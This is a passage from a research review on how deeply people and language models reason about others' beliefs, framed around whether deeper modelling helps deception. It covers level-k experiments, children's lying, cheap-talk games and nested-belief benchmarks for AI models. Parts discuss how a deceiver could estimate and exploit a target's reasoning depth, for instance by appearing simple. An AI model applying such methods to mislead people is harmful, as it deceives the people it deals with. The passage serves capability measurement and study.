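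Friedenberg and Kneeland looked for a gap between how far people reason and how far they trust others to be rational. In their example, Bob plays two games in which Ann's payoffs differ. He thinks there is a one-in-five chance that Ann will ignore her best option and go for a possible payoff of 6, because six is her lucky number, so his best choices are d in the first game and a in the second. The usual test would classify him as a shallow reasoner because he did not choose b and a. But he changed his choice when Ann's payoffs changed, so he must be thinking about how she decides. At least 60% of participants had this gap, and on average they earned more than those without it.

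According to Chen and colleagues, an earlier analysis by Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland also suggested that some people who seem to reason badly in ring games may reason well about opponents they expect to be irrational.

Expectations about an opponent do not fully explain how deeply people reason. In an experiment by Bosch-Rosa and Meissner, also reviewed by Chen and colleagues, each person played both sides of a two-person guessing game and kept the winnings of both. Players therefore did not have to guess how clever an opponent was, yet 69% failed to choose the equilibrium. *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?* describes ring games in which players move in sequence and need one more step of reasoning to make the same choice as before. More than half of the level-2 and level-3 players could not take that extra step. A participant in an experiment by Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland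 (2022) described the effort: "my head is hurting from this back-and-forth thinking ad infinitum."

The two sets of ring-game results conflict less than they seem to. Friedenberg and Kneeland count a person as reasoning further if she responds to how others might be deciding, even if she considers them irrational. In the sequential games, she has to calculate another best response to count as reasoning further. She could easily suspect that her neighbour is choosing by some method and still be unable to work out what it is.

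### The same person in another game

How deeply a person reasons about others seems to depend partly on the type of game. Stahl and Wilson (1995) found that 72% of people kept a stable depth across games of a single type, but this consistency mostly disappears across different types. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) found only limited consistency between two families of games. Cerigioni and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.10 between people's depths in ring games and in guessing games. They warn in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games* (2020) that the choice of game can distort an estimate of a person's depth enough to invalidate it.

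Chen and colleagues suspected that changing expectations were the cause. They had people play ring games and two-person guessing games against computers, which they described as fully rational, and against choices that other participants had made earlier. Participants reached higher levels against the computers, where they had no reason to think less deeply than they could.

People's levels were also more consistent when they played against computers. About 38% had the same level in both kinds of game, 6 percentage points more than expected by chance. Against human choices, the match was no better than chance. Chen and colleagues call levels against computers "remarkably stable", but the margin is small, and most people still changed level. A person's level seems to be a weak trait that shows up when expectations are controlled but not in ordinary play.

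People who did better on tests of reflection and of reasoning backwards from the end of a game tended to reason at higher levels. Short-term memory made no significant difference, which is some evidence against the working-memory argument behind the cognitive hierarchy model.

### What a deceiver would face

Someone who wants to deceive a stranger would therefore learn little from a single figure for how deeply people reason. In Costa-Gomes and Crawford's experiment, most people with an identifiable rule were level-1 or level-2, but about one in eight of all participants played the equilibrium. A trick designed for level-2 targets would fail on many people who reason differently. Knowing how the stranger had behaved in an unrelated situation would not help much either.

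The mix also depends on how sophisticated people think their opponent is. The Mod game players reasoned more deeply because they knew that the software was sophisticated, and a suspicious target might do the same. A deceiver therefore has a reason to seem simple. If people are generally as slow to revise their opinion of an opponent as the players in the fixed-sum games were, that impression could last for some time. Incentives have less predictable effects. Making extra steps free in the 11–20 game led students to reason less deeply, because the change also affected what they expected of one another.

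A deceiver could still try to estimate the mix of reasoning depths in a population. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, estimated such a mix for harmless purposes using GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They instructed copies of the model to reason strategically to different degrees, and chose the combination that best matched Arad and Rubinstein's data, which came from fewer than 250 students. They then generated more than 880,000 new games, drew 1,500 at random, and had 4,500 people play one each. In the average game, the simulation assigned 1.48 times as much probability to people's actual choices as the cognitive hierarchy model did, and 1.38 times as much as equilibrium did. These predictions are about a crowd's first move, so a deceiver dealing with one person over several rounds would also have to notice when she starts to think harder.

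## Whether deeper modellers deceive better: simulations and human experiments

Knowing how deeply a target is thinking helps a deceiver only if he can think a step further and that step makes his deception work better. Simulations can test the value of an extra step directly, while experiments on children and adults come closer to real deception.

### Adding one order at a time

In *Higher-order social cognition in rock-paper-scissors*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij measured how much an agent gains from each extra order of theory of mind. An agent played 20 rounds against an opponent one order lower, scoring 1 for each win and −1 for each loss. They averaged the scores from 1,000 such matches for every combination of the two players' learning speeds, which range from 0 to 1 and set how much weight a player gives to the latest round.

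Suppose a ToM1 agent has seen his opponent play a lot of rock, and on that basis alone gives her only a 20% chance of playing scissors next. He also thinks she expects him to play paper, which leads him to predict that she will play scissors. If his confidence in this second prediction is 0.9, he expects scissors with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, so he plays rock 92% of the time. With a learning speed of 0.6, his confidence rises to 0.96 if she does play scissors and drops to 0.36 if she doesn't. All these confidences start at zero, so even a ToM4 agent begins by playing like a ToM0 agent.

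The first two orders of theory of mind gave agents a large advantage. A ToM1 agent with a learning speed above 0.1 beat a ToM0 opponent on average, however fast the opponent learned, and its average score reached 0.9 in the best conditions. A ToM2 agent did about as well against a ToM1 opponent, though it had to learn slightly faster. A ToM3 agent's average score against a ToM2 opponent stayed below 0.3. When a ToM4 agent played a ToM3 agent, the faster learner won, so the fourth order gave no further advantage.

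De Weerd and colleagues repeated the simulation with five moves, each beaten by exactly one other, and the third and fourth orders again added little, so the small number of moves does not explain this decline. It may instead occur because deeper opponents are harder to predict, though they did not test this. A ToM1 opponent combines two ways of choosing her move, while a ToM2 opponent combines three and shifts between them as her confidence changes. The ToM3 agent's third-order prediction assumes that the ToM2 opponent never uses first-order reasoning, so it describes her well only some of the time.

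Even first-order theory of mind helped much less in rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, where each move loses to two others. A ToM1 agent's best average score against a ToM0 opponent fell from 0.9 to 0.3. De Weerd and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a single best reply, which makes the opponent less predictable.

Part of the drop, however, comes from the simulated agents predicting only one reply. If a ToM1 agent has been playing paper, its opponent will answer with scissors or lizard, and rock beats both. But the agent settles on one prediction, say scissors, and is then as likely to play Spock as rock. Spock also beats scissors, but it loses to lizard. There is a similar safe choice whichever move the agent has been playing, so a ToM1 agent that allowed for both replies could do much better without any extra depth.

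These simulations support the relative-advantage claim for the first two orders but are evidence against further gains from higher orders. Both conclusions depend on the model, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, nobody sends messages, extra orders carry no penalty, and each agent assumes that it and its opponent learn at the same speed.

### Arms races and the price of depth

Outside a simulation, deeper modelling usually has drawbacks. According to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, humans became so intelligent largely because they had to deal with one another. Outwitting a rival requires more cleverness than the rival has, whereas a practical problem such as cracking a nut requires a fixed amount. If everyone tries to stay ahead, this could lead to an arms race in intelligence.

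Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, studied when such a race would favour deceivers. In their model, members of a large population meet at random and play a game. Each member has preferences and a cognitive level, and higher levels carry a larger deduction from the member's payoff. When two members of different levels meet, the higher one has some chance of deceiving the lower one. If he succeeds, he sees her preferences and controls what she expects him to do. If he fails, or if their levels are equal, they see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium. Types with higher payoffs become more common.

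Say that two people who cooperate earn 3 each, while someone who cheats a cooperator earns 4. A person whose preferences are visible gains nothing from wanting to cheat, because others can refuse to cooperate with him. Deception gets around this and earns him an extra 1 each time it works. To find out whether it is worthwhile, Heller and Mohlin calculate the effective cost of deception, which is the lowest value, across all the higher levels, of

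(cost of reaching the level) / (probability of deceiving someone at the lowest level).

Suppose level 2 costs 0.3 and deceives a lowest-level partner 20% of the time, a ratio of 1.5, while level 3 costs 0.6 and succeeds 50% of the time, a ratio of 1.2. The effective cost is then 1.2, which is more than the gain of 1, so honest cooperation is stable. If level 3 instead succeeded 75% of the time, its ratio would be 0.8, and deceivers would spread because a level-3 deceiver would gain an average of 0.75 per meeting for a cost of 0.6.

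The deceivers could not form a stable population either. Members at the highest level cannot deceive their equals. If they treat one another badly, a newcomer can invade by copying how they treat everyone else while cooperating with its own kind. Heller and Mohlin prove that in almost all games, a population is stable only if its members' play maximises their combined payoff. In the example, this requires cooperation, but easy deception undermines it, so no mix of types is stable.

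Rock-paper-scissors is one of the exceptions, because the players' payoffs always sum to zero. Heller and Mohlin describe a stable population for this game in which several levels coexist. Members at higher levels beat those below them, but the payoff deducted for their extra sophistication cancels out their winnings.

Heller and Mohlin assume that depth helps people deceive, so their model cannot show that it does. They also assume that anyone who is good at deceiving is equally good at avoiding deception. They show that if depth does help, agents may stop adding levels because of the added burden, even though a further level would make them better deceivers.

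### Children who are learning to lie

Children start lying at around two or three, and their understanding of other people's beliefs develops over the following years. *Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14. Children with better theory of mind tended to lie more or better, but the correlation was only 0.23, so theory of mind accounts for about 5% of the variation in lying.

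The link between theory of mind and lying was strongest for keeping up a lie and weakest for telling one spontaneously. It was also stronger for first-order theory of mind than for second-order, which does not suggest that each added layer improves lying further. But the comparison may understate the role of second-order ability, because researchers often test it in school-age children, many of whom already lie competently. These are also correlations, so something else that develops with age could be driving both skills.

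*Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (Ding, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) gives better evidence about cause because it reports a training experiment, with 42 three-year-olds who had not yet started lying. They were identified with a hiding game, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*. A child hid a candy under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where it was and looked under the cup the child pointed to, so the child could keep the candy only by pointing to the wrong one. The 42 children had told the truth ten times in a row, even though this meant losing a sticker they wanted.

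Some of these children then had six training sessions about beliefs. In one exercise, they saw that a pencil box did not contain pencils, and had to work out what someone who had not looked inside would think it held. The others practised reasoning about physical quantities. Afterwards, the children trained on beliefs began to deceive the experimenter consistently, and they were still lying more than the other group a month later.

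The training therefore seems to have caused the lying, which supports a causal role for first-order belief understanding. This result does not show that children need such training, or such understanding, to win the game. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* that the untrained group also lied more and more over repeated days of testing. A child who loses a candy every time she points to the correct cup could learn to point to the other one without thinking about what the experimenter believes.

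Two other findings suggest that success at simple deception does not always go with an understanding of false beliefs. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 children three times, about four months apart, starting when they were nearly four. Understanding false beliefs did not predict how the children's lying developed. Three other abilities predicted it better: understanding that people want different things, understanding that someone who has not seen something may not know about it, and being able to hold back an impulse. To lie about a hidden candy, a child may only need to realise that the other person doesn't know where it is.

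The review *Deceptive behaviour in autism* describes a study of 14 autistic adolescents and adults. Six of them succeeded in a deception task, but only two of those six could correctly predict where their opponent would look for the hidden object. The other four may have followed a rule that happened to work, though they may also have understood more than they could put into words. Either way, a successful deception is weak evidence that the deceiver predicted its effect on the target.

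### Keeping the story straight

Second-order understanding seems to matter more after a child has told the lie. A child who has denied peeking at a hidden toy gives herself away if she then "guesses" exactly what it is, a mistake psychologists call semantic leakage. To avoid it, she has to consider what the adult thinks she knows. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors Involved in Primary School-age* reports that among preschoolers, first-order understanding of false beliefs predicted lying, while second-order understanding predicted control of semantic leakage.

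Polite lies show a similar division. As Gao and colleagues recount, Talwar and colleagues found that children as young as three would pretend to like a disappointing present. Williams and colleagues found that primary-school children with better second-order understanding were better at maintaining such lies, but not significantly more likely to tell them.

Gao and colleagues tested whether more advanced training would lead children to tell polite lies. They randomly assigned 66 children aged nine and ten, all of whom had told the truth about a bad present, to two groups. One group spent four weekly sessions discussing stories about misunderstandings, persuasion, double bluffs and jokes, including what one character thought another was thinking. The other group discussed stories about physical events.

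The researchers then gave each child another bad present, such as a garbage bag, and asked how they liked it. A child scored one point for a polite lie and another for backing it up with a plausible explanation.

| Average score | Before training | Two weeks after | Six months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind (out of 8), trained group | 3.88 | 6.47 | 3.81 |
| Theory of mind (out of 8), control group | 3.88 | 3.52 | 4.12 |
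| Polite lying (out of 2), trained group | 0 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Polite lying (out of 2), control group | 0 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

Lying in the trained group rose and fell with theory of mind, as expected if there is a causal link. But the experiment was small, and a different student teacher led each group, so differences in teaching could explain some of the effect. The training also mixed several kinds of story, so we cannot tell whether second-order reasoning was the part that produced the effect. Polite lies are also not strategic deception in the sense used here, because the child tells them for someone else's benefit.

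Taken at face value, the studies of children suggest that the benefit of an extra order of belief reasoning depends on the task. First-order understanding helps with a one-off lie, while second-order understanding helps when someone asks follow-up questions, though the evidence for the latter is mostly correlational. The studies provide little evidence about third-order reasoning.

### Adults paid to exaggerate

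Psychologists often score a child's lie only as told or not told, whereas economists can measure how far an adult's message departs from the truth and how much the sender earns from it. *Pinocchio's Pupil* (Wang, Spezio and Camerer, 2009) used a game in which a sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and sends the receiver a number from the same range. The receiver then picks a number. The receiver earns most if the pick equals the secret number, and the sender earns most if it equals the secret number plus a bias of 0, 1 or 2, which both players know. Each player gets 110 points if the pick is their ideal number, about 20 fewer if it is one away, and about 53 fewer if it is two away.

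Wang and colleagues take truth-telling as the anchor. A level-0 receiver believes the message, so a level-1 sender exaggerates by the size of the bias. A level-1 receiver discounts the message by the same amount, so a level-2 sender exaggerates further. With a bias of 1, the senders' messages are:

| Secret number | Level-0 sender | Level-1 sender | Level-2 sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
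| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the secret number is 1, the sender wants the receiver to pick 2. A level-1 receiver subtracts one from the sender's message, so he should say 3. If he says 2, she picks 1 and he loses 20 points. A receiver who believes him picks whatever number he says, so saying 3 to her also loses him 20 points. The second step of reasoning gains him 20 points against the level-1 receiver but loses him 20 against the one who believes him, which is another case of overshooting.

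When the bias is 2, the messages should carry no information in equilibrium, but in the experiment the correlation between the secret number and the receiver's choice was still about 0.3. Cai and Wang (2006) had already reported this pattern in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*. Senders revealed more than equilibrium predicts, and receivers relied on the messages more, but both sides' average earnings were still close to the equilibrium prediction. *Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) reports similar overcommunication among people in Taiwan.

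Wang and colleagues classified 18% of senders as level-0, 25% as level-1, 25% as level-2 and 18% as equilibrium players. Another 14% fitted a "sophisticated" type, which gives the best response to how receivers actually behave. This type sends the same messages as a level-2 sender when the bias is 1 and as a level-3 sender when the bias is 2, because those messages are the best replies to level-1 receivers. A sender who reasoned through more steps could not have expected to earn more from these receivers.

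The scale also limits how much a deeper sender can exaggerate. With a bias of 2, level-1, level-2 and equilibrium senders all say 5 whenever the secret number is 3 or more. When many senders exaggerate this much, receivers learn less from their messages and have less reason to believe them. Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, found a similar pattern in a game with two competing senders, whose exaggeration increased over time until communication began to break down. Wang and colleagues also found a weak movement towards equilibrium over 45 rounds.

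None of these experiments changed how deeply anyone reasoned. The levels are estimates from people's messages, and they depend on truth-telling being the right anchor. Cai and Wang also considered another explanation, in which players have no fixed level but make random mistakes, and mistakes that reduce their payoff more are less common.

Eye-tracking gives some independent support for the levels. Wang and colleagues recorded where senders looked in a table of payoffs. Senders they had classified as level-1 tended to look at the outcomes a level-1 sender would need to compare, and level-2 senders tended to look one step further. But senders looked about five times as long at payoffs for the true number as at those for any other number. The receiver doesn't know the true number, so a sender fully taking her point of view would have considered the other numbers too.

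With a bias of 2, senders who attended more to the receiver's payoffs sent messages that were 0.88 away from the truth on average, compared with 0.71 for those who attended less. This fits the idea that people who think more about a target mislead her more, but it is only a correlation. Senders in this version had to study the payoffs to work out the bias, so the better deceivers may have been more careful players.

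Looking closely at the payoffs could also give a sender away. Wang and colleagues calculated that receivers could have earned 16% to 21% more if they had known where the sender was looking as well as what he said. Senders' pupils widened more when they told bigger lies, perhaps from guilt or mental effort. A receiver with this information could resist deception without adding another layer to her model of the sender.

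### Reading too much into behaviour

Extra depth can also make an agent worse off by leading it to see strategy where there is none. In the rock-paper-scissors simulations, de Weerd and colleagues included opponents with a learning speed of zero, which choose moves with fixed probabilities. A ToM3 agent with a learning speed of 1 loses to such an opponent on average. It cannot reliably tell this opponent from a ToM2 agent that is trying to outguess it, so it responds to plans the opponent does not have.

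This problem disappeared in the five-move game where each move has a single best reply, because a wrong theory is less likely to predict the opponent's choice by luck when there are more moves. In rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, however, ToM3 agents that learned too quickly lost on average to ToM2 opponents that learned slowly. Deeper modelling was riskiest when agents drew strong conclusions from very little evidence.

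A player can lose just as much by suspecting an honest opponent. In the row-and-column game that Alon and colleagues simulated, a DoM(2) column player who expects a bluff chooses the right-hand column whatever her opponent does, and so loses 2 points a round if he is honest.

Over 12 rounds she loses 24 points that a DoM(0) player would have kept. She sees her losses only at the end, so she can't use them to correct her mistake. The same suspicion earns her 2 points a round against a real bluffer, so if she has to assume throughout either that the other player is bluffing or that they aren't, suspicion gains her points on average only when she thinks a bluff is more likely than not.

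## Measuring depth in language models with nested belief questions

To tell whether a language model reasons more deeply than the person it is dealing with, researchers need to measure its depth. Many have used short stories in which characters see different things. The model reads the story, then answers a question about what one character thinks another thinks. Each extra "thinks" in the question adds a layer of belief, but the model may be able to answer correctly without reasoning about that layer.

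### Early scores

*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended such tests from second-order to fourth-order questions. In each story, five characters enter a room where an object sits in a container. They leave one at a time, and some move the object before they go. The questions range from "Where is the pear really?" to "Where does Ann think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the pear is?" In half of the stories, characters also make false claims about the object afterwards, and a listener believes a claim only if the speaker left the room after the listener did.

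GPT-4, the best of the four models tested, got about 59% of the questions right, and asking it to reason step by step made little difference. He et al. also used a stricter score, which credits an answer only if the model also answered every easier question about the same story correctly. On that score, accuracy fell from nearly perfect for questions about reality to nearly zero for fourth-order questions.

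*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2026) reported much better results for models of the same generation. Street, Siy and colleagues wrote seven stories about situations such as office rivalry and marital infidelity, each with true-or-false statements about what the characters think, want or feel. GPT-4 judged 88.6% of these statements correctly, and people judged 90.4% correctly. At the highest level, GPT-4 scored 93% and people 82%, though the difference was not statistically significant. At the level below, people scored significantly higher, at 98% to GPT-4's 82%.

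Guessing gives an expected score of 50% on a true-or-false test. LaMDA, an older Google model, answered "true" every time and got exactly half of the statements right. More than 29,000 people judged one statement each, and Street and colleagues took the majority answer as the human answer. The human score is therefore the accuracy of a group rather than of a typical person, since a majority can be right even when nearly half of the individuals are wrong.

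The levels in this test also differ from orders of belief, because they include the respondent's own mental state as a layer and count mental-state verbs that stand side by side as well as nested ones. According to You and colleagues, statements at level six, the highest, contain only three or four nested layers.

### One question, two depths

The same question can have a different effective order in different stories. One example is "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" In one version of the story, all four watch Amy put the cake in the fridge, and nobody touches it again.

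In another version, everyone starts out in the kitchen and they leave one by one:

| Event | Who sees it | Question it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dan puts the cake on the table, then leaves | Amy, Ben, Carol, Dan | Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks it is? |
| 2. Carol moves it to the fridge, then leaves | Amy, Ben, Carol | Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks it is? |
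| 3. Ben moves it to the cupboard, then leaves | Amy, Ben | Where does Amy think Ben thinks it is? |
| 4. Amy moves it to the oven | Amy | Where does Amy think it is? |

To find the effective order of a question with k layers, shorten it to its first j names and look for the latest event that settles the shortened question. An event settles it if Amy saw the event, thinks Ben saw it too, thinks Ben thinks Carol saw it, and so on down the chain. Call that event s_j, and repeat for every j from 1 to k. The effective order r is the number of different events on the list:

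r = |{s_1, s_2, …, s_k}|.

In the first version, the same event appears four times and the effective order is one. In the second version, the list is 4, 3, 2, 1, so the effective order is four.

An effective order of four can still come from remembering only the last character's opinion, a shortcut that can also inflate people's scores. In the second version, the shortcut gives the correct answer, the table, because Dan himself thinks the cake is there. The story's writer could block the shortcut by having Dan look through the window, unnoticed, as the cake goes into the oven. Dan would then think the cake is in the oven, but the correct answer would still be the table. You et al. check for such coincidences separately.

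They applied both checks to Hi-ToM. Of its 120 fourth-order questions, only three (2.5%) need four distinct events, and 89 need one or two. The average effective order rises only from 1.40 for second-order questions to 2.07 for fourth-order ones. For 85% of the fourth-order questions, the correct answer is also the answer to a shortened question or the object's actual location. More than half of the missing layers are missing because a character saw the same event as the others, and another third because nobody moved the object while a character was away.

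The audit also found errors in Hi-ToM's answer key. The dataset contains two copies of each question, with different instructions. For 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions, the key lists different correct answers for the two copies, so a model that gives the same answer to both can't get both right.

The statements that Street and colleagues used have a similar problem, since none above their level three has a distinct event behind every layer. This part of the audit is less certain because a language model identified the relevant events, whereas Hi-ToM's stories come with a log of who did what.

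### Questions that need every layer

You et al. then wrote their own test, HopToM. They decided who would see what before writing each story, and in each of the 1,000 main questions they made every layer depend on a different event. The stories include secret observers, liars, latecomers and people who misread what they see. Models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and in the main runs they answered without extended reasoning.

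| Correct answers (%) | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Average of the four models | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
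| People | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

Two of the models did slightly better at fifth order than at fourth. You and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of the design. The deepest layer of belief always depends on one of the earliest events, so a model that names an early location may be right by luck.

The human figures come from a pilot with 20 people, who each read three stories and could not reread them while answering, whereas the models had access to the full text. People got more than 40% of even the first-order questions wrong, so poor memory probably explains much of their difficulty. The pilot therefore doesn't show that these models reason more deeply than people.

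HopToM shows how much shortcuts help. Its control questions name just as many layers as the main questions but can be answered with less work, because some layers share an event or an easier question has the same answer. At fourth order, people got 41.7% of the controls right, compared with 6.7% of the main questions (four answers out of 60). GPT-6 Sol also did better on the controls, but by a smaller margin, and the other three models did badly on both.

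Scores also changed with the answer format. When You et al. offered seven options, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy on the written stories rose from 34.0% to 92.4%, GPT-6 Sol's barely changed, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 36.2% to 30.0%. Ranking these models by depth would therefore give a different order in each format. Options can give hints and let a model eliminate wrong answers, but that does not explain why Claude Opus 5.5 gained so much more than the others.

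Language models have compared more favourably with people in games. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, found that GPT-5 adjusted its depth to its opponent in repeated rock-paper-scissors and outperformed human players. They argue that story tests reveal little about how a model reaches its answer, since it can choose the right one without simulating anyone's mental state.

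### How models find an answer

Some researchers have looked for that process inside the models. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied first-order questions about two characters. Say that Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model appears to answer in three steps:

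1. As it reads, it labels each character, container and drink by order of mention. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels "second character", "second container" and "second drink" together.
2. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it looks back to where their labels occur together and retrieves "second drink".
3. It uses that label to look back again and retrieve the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues tested this account by copying part of the model's internal state from one story to another. For example, if Carla comes first in the other story and fills the cup with tea, the model retrieves the label "first drink". When they copied that label into the original story, the model consistently answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories but is the first drink in the original. If the text states that one character can see what the other does, a similar lookback adds the observed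 character's actions to what the observer knows.

This is a systematic method rather than a guess based on familiar wording, but the experiments cover only one layer of belief. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) gives some preliminary evidence about a second. In one small model, the part of the internal state that holds the content of a first-order belief also holds that of a second-order one. In another, a separate component selects the nested point of view. Going one layer deeper might therefore require a new way of selecting information but no new place to store it.

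Models seem to make many of their errors on HopToM because they select the wrong information. You et al. tested two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, by hiding one paragraph at a time while the model answered. When an answer was correct, hiding the paragraph that settled the full question typically made that answer more than 100,000 times less probable, while hiding the paragraphs that settled the shortened questions had little effect.

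At fourth order, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's would have been correct for a shortened question. In the cake story, a model making this mistake might say "the fridge", which is where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is. In these errors, the paragraph for the shortened question usually influenced the answer most, and the paragraph the model should have used had almost no influence.

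### Leaving the nesting to a program

In HopTrace, also by You and colleagues, an ordinary program takes over the selection. The model reads the story once and records, for each event, where the object went, who saw it, and who knew or wrongly assumed that someone else saw it. The program then searches backwards through the records for the latest event that settles the question. It would trace the cake question to event 1 and answer "the table", even if Dan had secretly looked through the window.

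The table below gives average scores for the same four models on questions that need every layer. The first row covers stories written as prose and as dialogue, while the next three cover only prose.

| Method | 4th order (%) | 5th order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| TimeToM, the best earlier method at these orders | 48.3 | 42.5 |
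| HopTrace | 70.3 | 81.0 |
| Direct answer with extended reasoning | 60.5 | 57.9 |
| HopTrace with extended reasoning | 83.2 | 85.8 |

With HopTrace, the models scored higher on fifth-order questions than on second-order ones, where they scored 67.0%, so nesting was no longer the main difficulty. The remaining errors seem to come from misreading the story. On a subset of 90 questions, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 100% when You and colleagues replaced the models' records with correct ones. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well when they, instead of the program, applied the search rules to their own records, but the other two models' scores dropped to about 30%.

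The models are the same in every row, so the depth they can reach depends on their tools and reasoning time. An AI agent that can write and run code could build a program like this, so a test that withholds tools may underestimate how deeply the agent can reason in use. The extra computation is modest. HopTrace used about 4,200 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to answer nine questions about a story, while a method that builds up each character's perspective in turn used about 165,000 to answer five.

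Changing the prompt alone can greatly change a model's score. Steele and colleagues tested two small models that had not been trained to follow instructions. When given only a few worked examples, the models got 11% and 37% of second-order questions right. With a prompt that split the task into two steps, first what Ben believes and then what Anna thinks Ben believes, they got 99% and 100%. A model that fails a nested question may therefore already have the ability to answer it, but not have been prompted in a way that led it to use that ability.

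These aids may help less with real deception. In HopToM, each character has one definite belief, based on what they saw or heard. It leaves out uncertainty, partial trust and beliefs that people infer from indirect cues. A used-car seller may have to guess whether the buyer noticed the oil under the car, and how far she trusts him. Tracking several such guesses at each level would make the computation grow exponentially again, as in an I-POMDP. HopTrace searches only one set of records, so its computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

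A method that succeeds on one test may also do much worse on another. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes RecToM, in which the model works out what the first character saw, then uses only that to work out what the second character saw from the first one's point of view, and so on. With GPT-5.4, RecToM answered all of 400 selected Hi-ToM questions correctly, whereas ordinary step-by-step reasoning answered 71% of the fourth-order ones correctly. When You and colleagues tried RecToM with their four models, it averaged 54.9% on HopToM's main questions. But their version also scored only 72% on Hi-ToM, so HopToM's greater difficulty explains only part of the drop.

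### Whether more reasoning helps

Extended reasoning roughly tripled the four models' direct scores at fourth order, but an earlier study had found that it could lower accuracy. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o3, an older reasoning model, on Hi-ToM, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 69.3% at the highest. Another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, made most of its errors in long responses of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from such results that theory of mind improves with better-structured reasoning rather than with more of it.

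A simpler explanation may be that some of the long failures reached the token limit before giving an answer. Gong and colleagues limited responses to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters of English, wherever a model allowed it. This explanation would also fit their finding that a small Qwen model's accuracy rose from 48% to 71% when they stopped it after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and made it answer at once. The errors in Hi-ToM's answer key also make the comparison harder to interpret, because they are most common at the higher orders, where Gong and colleagues saw the longest failures.

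## Measuring depth in language models with games

In a game, a language model has to act on its beliefs about another player. This is closer to what a deceiver does than a story test, where the model only has to say what someone believes. Researchers infer from the model's choice how many steps of reasoning led to it. This works only if players who reason to different depths make different choices, and in many games they don't.

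### When two levels look alike

Suppose two people are dividing ten books. Each writes down how many they want. If the demands add up to ten or less, each person gets what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets any. The best response to any demand is to ask for whatever is left. If a level-0 player asks for seven, a level-1 player asks for three, and a level-2 player asks for seven again. A demand of seven could therefore come from someone who has reasoned two levels deep or from someone who hasn't thought about the other player. Zhang and Sarkar point out that an earlier study of language models used a negotiation game with this flaw.

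They propose a condition that any game must meet before it can reveal depth. Write a(k) for the choice of a level-k player. A game distinguishes levels up to K if

a(j) ≠ a(k) for all levels j < k ≤ K.

Every game with a finite number of choices eventually fails this condition. Each level's choice depends only on the choice of the level below, so once a choice recurs, the sequence loops. K is therefore at most one less than the number of different choices in the sequence.

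The 11–20 game meets the condition for its first ten levels, but its published results may be in a model's training data, so Zhang and Sarkar changed the numbers. In their version, each player asks for an amount from 50 to 70 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly two less than the other also gets a bonus of 24, and a player who asks for exactly one less gets a bonus of 8. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player asks for 68, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

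Even here, a correct answer does not prove that a model reasoned through every level. After computing 68 and 66, it might extend the pattern by subtracting two for each further level, without working out what anyone thinks.

### Ring 11–20

To rule out this shortcut, Zhang and Sarkar designed a game called Ring 11–20. Five players sit in a ring, and each chooses a number from 1 to 20 and receives that many points. A player gets 10 more if her number is exactly 3 less than her left neighbour's, and 3 more if it is exactly 7 more than her right neighbour's. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and chooses 20. A player at any higher level expects both neighbours to be one level below her, and so to choose the same number, a. She has three options worth considering:

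- She can choose a − 3, which earns a − 3 + 10 = a + 7.
- If a is 13 or less, she can choose a + 7, which earns a + 7 + 3 = a + 10.
- She can choose 20 regardless of her neighbours, which earns at least 20.

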